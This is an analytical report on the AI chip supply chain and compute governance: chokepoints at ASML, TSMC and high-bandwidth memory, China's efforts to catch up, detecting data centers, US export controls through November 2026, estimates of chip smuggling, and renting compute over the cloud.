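The design of an AI chip is a set of files that specify how billions of transistors connect. Many chip companies only design chips and pay another company to manufacture them. Hwang described Nvidia and AMD, which shared the whole GPU market in 2017, as "fabless" for this reason. Chip design has few large sellers, but it isn't a chokepoint, because a rich company with good engineers can design its own AI chip within a few years, as Google, Amazon and Huawei have done. The software that engineers use to design chips is harder to replace, since most of it comes from three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay on China's chip industry, reports that Huawei's design arm has nonetheless built a tool that makes chips easier to test, and probably has the source code of one major vendor's software.

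The next step is lithography, in which a machine projects the design, one layer at a time, onto a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter), compared with 193 for the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. An EUV machine produces this light by firing lasers at tin, then steers it through a vacuum with mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it.

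ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. It also has an estimated 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Immersion machines put a thin layer of liquid over the wafer to sharpen the image. Beijing aims to produce the first chips from a Chinese EUV machine in 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 more realistic, and some Korean specialists doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. EUV lithography is the clearest chokepoint in the chain, although Beijing's target date falls within the five-year period.

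In the factory, or fab, engineers repeat the lithography for each layer. Between exposures, other machines etch material away, deposit new films and clean the wafer. The share of finished chips that work is called the yield. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, use EUV to mass-produce processors. Virtually every frontier AI model relies on TSMC's chips, according to the think tank CEPA, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* reports that Samsung was still trying to raise the yield of its newest process in mid-2026. Samsung and Intel have had plenty of money and access to the same ASML machines for years, but they have won little of the AI chip business. Leading-edge fabrication is therefore also a chokepoint, and would remain one even if ASML had a competitor.

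AI chips calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, a computer's ordinary short-term memory, connected by wiring that runs vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in volume. Han and Li write in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that in October 2025 all three were preparing to mass-produce a new generation, HBM4, while the Chinese company CXMT had reportedly just delivered samples of the older HBM3. CXMT, which was founded in 2016 and is well funded, has needed about a decade to get this far. HBM is a chokepoint, but a weaker one than EUV because it has three suppliers and a persistent challenger.

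Packaging then joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does much of this work, and Counterpoint Research lists advanced packaging among the services in tight supply in mid-2026. However, the wiring is much coarser than the transistors, so companies can make it with older equipment, and CXMT has been investing in its own packaging plant in Shanghai. Since it seems that more investment can ease the shortage, there is little reason to call packaging a chokepoint.

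### Market shares, then and now

| Step | Early figure | Latest figure | Chokepoint in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia had 72.8% of all GPUs in 2017 and over 90% of data-center GPUs in 2024 | Google's own chips were about a fifth of all AI compute at the end of 2025 | No |
| EUV lithography | ASML was the only seller in 2024 | ASML is the only seller | Yes |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC had 59% in 2016 | TSMC had 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 | Yes, at the leading edge |
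| High-bandwidth memory | The early texts paid it little attention | Three volume suppliers, none of them Chinese | Yes, but a weaker one |
| Advanced packaging | The early texts paid it little attention | In short supply | Doubtful |

TSMC gained more ground than the table suggests. Hwang's 59% covered only companies that manufacture solely for others, which left out Samsung because it also makes its own chips. TrendForce includes Samsung, at 5.9%. Without Samsung, TSMC's share in 2026 would be about 77%. Even with Samsung counted, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for contract manufacturing rose from about 3,700 in 2016 to about 5,350. TSMC's latest share is a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It is a share of revenue, so part of the rise reflects higher prices per wafer.

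All these figures combine old and new processes, and the newest processes have even fewer suppliers. Hwang reported in 2018 that AMD planned to split production of its next GPUs between TSMC and GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer. GlobalFoundries gave up on that generation of chips that August, and TSMC got the work.

Nvidia's numbers are harder to compare. The 2017 figure covers all GPUs, including those in gaming computers, while Sastry and colleagues counted only GPUs in data centers. Neither figure includes Google's TPUs, because they are not GPUs. A company could therefore hold 95% of the GPU market while losing ground in AI chips, and something like that seems to have happened. In 2018 Google provided TPUs only to a small group of researchers and offered limited use of them through its cloud. By the end of 2025 TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia's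 share cannot have been much above 80%. Hwang had warned of this sort of difficulty, since custom chips might be too varied to treat as a single market.

Buyers of AI chips have more designers to choose from, but they still depend on TSMC, which manufactures chips for Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. TrendForce says that demand for GPUs and custom AI processors kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometer production lines full. Kim (2026), in *TSMC Widens Market Share Gap with Samsung*, likewise attributes growth in contract manufacturing to the chips that big technology companies and AI startups design for themselves. Compared with 2018, an official in 2026 would have less influence over AI development through Nvidia alone and more through TSMC.

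High-bandwidth memory (HBM) went from a detail to a constraint. The early texts measured compute in operations, which leaves out memory. But a language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes, and the processor sits idle while it waits for data. By 2026, AI demand had pushed some memory prices up by hundreds or even thousands of percent in a year, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. The early texts were right that AI chips depend on a few hard-to-replace suppliers, but their list of those suppliers left out one of the most important.

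### The case that China is closing the gap

The premise fails if a rival makes comparable chips in volume without relying on the supplier at the chokepoint. China is the hardest test because its government has money, engineers and, since the American export controls of October 2022, a strong motive to do this.

The essay in American Affairs argues that exploiting chokepoints has already failed. Chinese fabs used to prefer foreign machines because they were better, so Chinese toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from until the export controls pushed the fabs to buy from them. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic equipment rose from about 10% of Chinese fabs' purchases to 35% in three years. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, passed the American firm KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest supplier of chipmaking equipment. The essay predicts that by 2028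 any new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with half its tools made in China.

Lithography has lagged behind those other tools but is advancing. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun making its own immersion machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and that it could generate EUV light. More than 3,000 researchers were working on the program, which Huawei coordinated. Some industry observers believe that a prototype has existed for about two years and that SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei, is already fitting it into a full production process. Nobody has verified this, but if it is true, a working machine could arrive before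 2030. Chinese engineers also know that EUV works, which ASML did not know when it started, and some of them used to work at ASML.

SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, has gone further without EUV than many people expected. TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made its Kirin 9030 processor with a process named N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes TechInsights as calling N+3 China's most advanced domestic chipmaking to date. A later teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in Notebookcheck's *Kirin 9030 Pro teardown reveals China's new playbook for advanced chipmaking*, found that N+3 rivals Intel's newest process in one respect. SMIC works without EUV by multipatterning, which splits a layer too fine for one DUV exposure into several coarser patterns and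 prints them in turn.

In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, announced a design method named LogicFolding and said that Huawei would make 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031 without EUV. (Such numbers name generations of technology and no longer measure any particular part of a chip.) The method is meant to fit in more transistors and cut the time that signals take to move around a chip, which makes up for transistors that cannot shrink much further. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei's present gap with TSMC at about five years. TSMC plans to start mass-producing 1.4-nanometer chips in 2028, so the gap will shrink to three years if both companies keep to their schedules. He Tingbo also said that a phone chip with LogicFolding would come out in the fall, and TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026)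 records its launch on September 7.

Memory may be the best evidence on this side. CXMT grew through technology transfer, hired talent and patient state capital, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*. Its reported yields on DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, have passed 80%, according to DIGITIMES, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* describes it as nearly as large as Micron, the American incumbent. Early in 2026 the American Affairs essay predicted that CXMT would make mostly HBM2 and a little HBM3. CXMT has since begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, and Alibaba and Cambricon are testing it with their AI processors, according to a report carried in The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*. Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's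 memory makers are ready* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose more than 500% on their first day of trading and that it was worth $523 billion within a week.

China may not need to match TSMC, because a country can build large AI systems with less advanced chips if it can make enough of them and has the electricity to run them.

### The reply from yields and volumes

The Shenzhen prototype has not made a working chip. By mid-2026 it had not even exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The American Affairs essay is positive about Chinese progress but cautious about the Reuters account, and notes that industry observers have seen no independent proof that the machine produces EUV light.

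The startup Langdao Silex unveiled another Chinese light source in October 2026 and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. If exposure time is inversely proportional to power, a wafer would take forty times as long to expose. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, a sixth of what ASML offers. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Korean experts have their own national interest in the matter, though this does not affect the wattage figures.

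China's output of about five immersion lithography machines a year is about 4% of the roughly 130 that ASML supplies. Many important components still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. The first Chinese machines are going to fabs for testing, not mass production, and the *Financial Times* compared an earlier version of the design to an ASML model from 2008.

SMIC's N+3 process does not use EUV, but it still runs on ASML immersion machines, which SMIC already owns. Every other advanced process in China also relies on ASML immersion machines. N+3 chips would therefore not show that China had escaped the lithography chokepoint even if they equaled TSMC's, which they do not. Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025) quotes TechInsights as finding N+3 "substantially less scaled" than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung, meaning that it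 packs transistors less tightly. TSMC has since moved on to 3 and 2 nanometers.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 will not be a viable way to make data-center chips, because the limitations of DUV, the newness of the process and the size of AI chips will together keep yields low. Yield falls steeply as chips get larger. If 70% of one-square-centimeter phone chips come out without a fatal defect, an AI chip six times as large has only about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of doing so, because all six square centimeters must be clean. At those rates, a standard wafer of about 700 square centimeters would produce nearly 500 good phone chips but only about 14 good AI chips. Designers can reduce this effect by adding spare circuits and switching off the broken ones, but they cannot eliminate it. Multipatterning lowers yields further, because each extra exposure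 can introduce a defect or misalign the pattern by a few nanometers.

TechInsights based its forecast on a phone chip and had no AI chips to examine. The problems that come from N+3 being new will also ease as the process matures, but the limits of DUV lithography will remain, and AI chips are not getting smaller.

How many AI chips China can make is uncertain. CEPA cites an American official's estimate in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, though the official ran the export controls and so had a reason to guess low. CEPA also says that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei reached that target and every chip matched an H100, the year's output would add only 3% to the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American Affairs essay gives a much higher ceiling of 3 million AI chips a year, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30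 good chips on each. China could make that many wafers in about a month with the advanced capacity the essay forecasts for the end of 2026, so capacity for processors may not be the tightest limit, even though phone chips compete for it.

Memory may be a tighter chokepoint. According to trade press coverage reposted on SemiWiki (2026), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's biggest bottleneck, and the company has relied on a stockpile of Samsung memory from before the export controls. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable. For SK Hynix, the figure is roughly 70%, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). HBM is built in stacks, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. With eight layers, 72% of stacks work if each layer has a 96% success rate, but only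 27% work if the rate is 85%. CXMT's good results with ordinary memory therefore don't carry over directly to HBM.

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. If the maker is Chinese and the quantities are large, the memory chokepoint is weaker than it looks. The Investor, a Korean outlet, still places CXMT years behind Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese research is advancing, however, and Huawei and CXMT are both due to present memory designs at a leading chip conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

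LogicFolding has so far appeared only in a phone chip. Huawei's reported 42% gain in overall performance compares the new phone with one that used the Kirin 9020 rather than the newer Kirin 9030. A faster phone is also weak evidence about how a much larger data-center chip would turn out. Huawei has promised the 1.4-nanometer chip for 2031.

Sales figures can also mislead. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and it has nearly caught Samsung in contract manufacturing. TrendForce attributes the growth mainly to early orders for PCs and notebooks, and to networking products and the supporting chips that AI servers need. TSMC's revenue was still thirteen times as large. Hwang's figures, which exclude Samsung, put SMIC at 6% of the market in 2016, and on the same basis it has about 5.7% now. After ten years of heavy state support, SMIC has kept pace with a fast-growing market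 but has not gained share.

Barbora Valockova of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy told Fortune that CXMT's rise "does not yet mean China is broadly catching up", which seems right for the supply chain as a whole. Nobody makes comparable AI chips in volume without ASML and TSMC, so the premise has held for EUV and for leading-edge fabrication. It looks less secure for HBM, where CXMT already has a product and mainly needs to make it reliably.

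### Why the narrow steps stayed narrow

Much of the knowledge needed to build EUV machines is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. After generating EUV light, engineers have to keep it steady, protect the mirrors from tin, hold the wafer in position to within a few nanometers and correct for small shifts caused by heat, all at production speed. A small fault in one part can disrupt the others. The American Affairs essay attributes ASML's advantage to this work of integration. Chinese teams can reuse some ideas and parts from DUV machines, such as the wafer handling and control software, but very little of the optics.

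Hiring experienced people has helped China only to a limited extent. The leader of one Chinese light-source team worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. The team's design converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

ASML also depends on suppliers that are hard to replace, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes its optics. Fabs need masks that carry the pattern for each layer, and only a few companies, chiefly IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, make the machines that write the most advanced masks. Fabs also need light-sensitive coatings, nearly flawless mask blanks, and thin protective films that can survive EUV light. A Chinese substitute has to solve all of these problems, so it will be ready only when the last one is solved. Huawei's network includes roughly two thousand companies, and about thirty of these companies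 or their partner institutes work on advanced lithography, which gives some idea of how much there is to rebuild.

Spending money does not always get a chipmaker to the leading edge, or even keep it there. Hwang describes how IBM was for years the only American company that could supply the Pentagon with trusted advanced chips, and government auditors found no near-term alternative. IBM had the expertise and a guaranteed customer, but too few orders. Its two main fabs lost $700 million over 2013 and 2014, and it then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them over.

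High production volume helps a chipmaker fund its next fab and improve its manufacturing. TSMC kept its capital spending near the top of a range of $52 billion to $56 billion, according to CEPA. It can afford this because its best production lines are full. Its engineers also learn from this production where defects arise, which raises yields and attracts more orders. A rival with few customers learns slowly, and it has trouble attracting more while its yields stay low.

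A common rule of thumb in manufacturing is that the cost of a product falls by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles. If two companies started from nothing and one made 130 lithography machines while the other made 5, the larger producer would have had 4.7 more doublings, and its cost per machine would be about a third of the smaller one's. ASML's real lead is bigger because it has been selling these machines for years.

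The same rule helps newcomers early on, when output doubles quickly. Since the end of 2025 China has required new fab capacity to use at least half domestic equipment, so its toolmakers have customers whether or not their machines are competitive. If China builds its planned twenty immersion machines in 2027, cumulative output will rise from 5 to 25. That is more than two doublings in a year, enough to cut costs by about 40%, provided the Japanese components arrive.

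## Whether chips can be tracked and withheld

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. This does not by itself show that a government can find large collections of chips or keep chips away from a particular country, although people often infer both. Even a product's only maker can lose track of it as soon as it ships.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of how states turn such a position into power. Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, where most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (they called this the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect). One of their main cases was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. American officials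 used its records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Control of a chip factory gives a government power over future supply but little over the chips already in the world, because a chip needs TSMC only to be manufactured and then runs for years without it. By contrast, disconnecting a bank from SWIFT takes effect at once, because the bank needs SWIFT for every payment.

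To deny chips to a country, a government needs five things to be true:

1. Few firms make the chips or the machines behind them.
2. Governments that are willing to block sales have legal power over those firms.
3. The barred country has no good substitute.
4. Few chips reach it through illegal resale.
5. It cannot simply rent chips somewhere else.

Only a few firms make the chips, and China has no good substitute yet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's. It is harder to establish how well governments cooperate, how many chips get past export controls, and how much computing power China rents.

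Denying chips to a country can still limit its compute when one control fails. The country's total compute is the sum of what it can still buy legally, what it makes, what it smuggles in and what it rents abroad. Closing one source reduces that total unless the others grow enough to replace it.

### What an outsider can see

A data center for frontier training is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. A 200-megawatt site needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, rows of transformers, and a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. Analysts can count this equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the site draws. Infrared images can also reveal heat from an undeclared site, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

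Large AI data centers take long enough to build that observers have plenty of time to notice them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the average time from approval to first operation is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The fastest projects take less time; the first 147 megawatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, came online after thirteen months.

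By December 2025 the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. An analyst who found a 100-megawatt site with the same equipment could infer that it held about 50,000 chips. This inference depends on guessing the equipment correctly, since older chips do less work with the same electricity.

Outsiders can make such estimates even in China, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, but they can't yet list every large AI data center. Epoch AI's public map of these sites covers a minority of the world's AI compute, according to the notes to its *AI Chip Owners explorer*. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Governments have better satellites than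 a research group and can demand records from companies on their own territory, so gaps in the public map are weak evidence that large sites can stay hidden from them.

Power use is also an unreliable sign of what the machines in a building are doing. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial models can draw power much as AI training does, and that no published study measures how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Cloud companies can identify workloads more reliably because they see how heavily each chip and network link is used. Researchers have used such records to build classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

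Even with a classifier that is 95% accurate, an inspector would have a lot of checking to do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the training jobs and 95% of the others. It would flag 95 training jobs and 45 other jobs, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

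All of this applies only to very large sites. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with about as many parameters as GPT-3, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a thousandth of what Abilene draws, and no satellite would pick out a site using so little power.

### Training across several sites

A developer can split a large training run across several buildings. Chips that train a model together must keep combining their results, which is easiest over the fast links inside a data center. But each site can also train separately for a while before the developer merges the results.

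Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, across several sites. Sending all the parameters over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites merge their copies after every step, they spend 94% of their time waiting. If they merge after every hundred steps, they spend about 14% of their time waiting, and a faster line would cut that further. The model may learn somewhat less from each step when merges are rare, but training across sites is still feasible.

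A 200-megawatt training run could be split across ten 20-megawatt sites, each of which would look like an ordinary commercial data center. If a different cloud company owned each site, each company would see only a tenth of the work, and Ansari reports that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across several providers.

A developer that spreads its chips across several sites still has to obtain the same number of them. Sales records still show roughly how much compute exists, even when nobody knows where all of it is. Regulators have also begun to count sites together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on very large clusters within a single data center, while an American export rule of November 2026 adds up "linked data centers", which share work over a network.

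The claim that outsiders can find a large concentration of chips has held for single sites of a hundred megawatts or more. It is unclear whether they could find every such site in a country that wanted to hide some, because the available data cover only sites that have been found. Satellite images are not enough to find training spread across many smaller sites, so an authority would need records from chip sellers and cloud companies.

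### American export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) outlines the policy up to early 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, covers the rule issued that November.

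| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | It extends the controls to more chips, including the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia had sold in China |
| December 2024 | It restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory to China |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declines to enforce |
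| April 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20, Nvidia's next weakened chip, and allows them again in July |
| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access to chips by Chinese companies and requires licenses for exports to five more countries |

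Before 2026, Washington never tried to stop all sales of AI chips to China. Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs there in 2024, mostly weakened versions, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A Chinese company with a large stock of Nvidia chips may have bought them legally, so its stock doesn't prove that chips can't be withheld.

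Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the three-month halt in H20 sales. The halt also gave Beijing a reason to distrust the supply. Once Washington allowed the sales again, Beijing itself restricted H20 imports.

It did much the same with the H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia had shipped the first chips by August 2026 but still forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

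Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 96,000 chips at about $25,000 each, roughly what H100s cost in several smuggling cases. If the report is right, most of the 600,000 were probably unsold. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so Beijing may have been keeping out as much compute as Huawei could add in 2026 even if Huawei met its production target.

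### Allies with their own rules

The American government has direct power over Nvidia, but ASML is Dutch, and several other chip equipment makers are Japanese. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, identified a gap in what the three governments had agreed to. Washington had made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted spare parts and upgrades, but they let their companies keep servicing machines that Chinese factories already owned.

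The gap matters because China makes its best chips on those machines. Rhodium Group cited a press report that SMIC had raised the yield on Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in a year, and argued that each month of foreign servicing gave SMIC more time to improve. The toolmakers replied that if they left, Chinese engineers they had trained would do the work, and foreign companies would no longer see what happened inside the factories. The MATCH Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would press allied governments to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

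Slow decisions also weakened the controls. News outlets described the planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile it.

### How many chips leaked

The most careful public estimate of smuggling, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's.

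Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second estimates how many chips dealers sold inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Intermediate values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer give 120,000 chips. If dealers handled 82% of the trade, the total is nearly 150,000, close to Epoch AI's final estimate of 169,000 for that year.

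Nearly 90% of the 282,000 comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The difference doesn't show where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI says that possibly none of them reached China.

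The share of smuggling that gets detected is even less certain. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. For a given amount of detected smuggling, the estimated total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

Two earlier estimates are similar in size. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, and a ChinaTalk analyst put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one and Epoch AI also took part of its dealer model from CNAS.

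Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

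Trade statistics from two countries seldom match exactly, because officials may value or classify the same goods differently, but a sixfold gap is large. The figure still isn't a count of smuggled chips, since nobody inspected the goods. It also can't be added to the 660,000, because it probably includes some of the same shipments.

Documents that name individual chips show a much smaller volume than the gap in the trade figures. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in six months of records and judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. Seizures are smaller still. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Nearly 250 seizures of that size would equal the gap in the trade figures.

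Chips can go missing on this scale because export controls restrict a sale but do not track the product afterwards. Ansari notes that the controls work only if someone can verify who is using a chip after the sale and detect when it moves to another country, and that they provide no way to do either. Washington has asked others to do this tracking. According to Fortune (2025), it wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered the country.

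Chipmakers could also build tracking into the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them.

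The smuggled chips also show how much satellites can miss. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents were H100s, they would draw more than 900 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or about half the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025. Newer chips would need less. Even so, the evidence that these chips exist comes from courts, journalists and customs offices, with hardly any from satellite images of the buildings where they run.

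### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to use one in Malaysia or Texas over the internet. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how common it was. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is an upper limit, not a likely figure, because it is more than half of all the compute that the large American cloud companies own. Even at the bottom of the range, China would have gained about as much compute from legal renting as from smuggling.

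The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap with a rule on November 19, 2026. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts qualifying American companies there.

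The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than fifty years to train Grok 4. The rule would therefore apply to clusters far too small for frontier training, including those of many companies that only want to run a model for their customers.

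Enforcement will depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud providers to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of the people using its chips. It is much too early to say whether the rule or the tool will work. Remote access may be easier to control than smuggling, because the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer's access at any time.

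### China's share, and what denial would predict

Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. If the United States and its allies had denied China all advanced chips from the start, China would have only the AI compute it could make itself, probably a few percent of the world total.

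Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 1.2 million of these were legal imports or Chinese chips, and the rest were smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a higher total, about 2.8 million, from what Chinese companies seem to need. A separate ChinaTalk estimate based on chip supplies was almost the same, though the author admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

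A 10% share does not prove that the controls worked, even though it looks small for the world's second-largest economy. The European Union faced no comparable ban, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute. Countries can also have few chips because they build slowly or invest little.

Prices are better evidence. Smuggled servers often sold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not have paid that if they could get enough of the same chips openly. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, described its limited access to GPUs as a serious obstacle. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has also been falling, according to Epoch AI's ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips.

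CNAS (2025), which supports stricter enforcement, found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. This supports both the defenders' claim that China still depended on American technology and the critics' claim that Chinese developers kept getting it. The two sides disagree about how much access the controls need to block.

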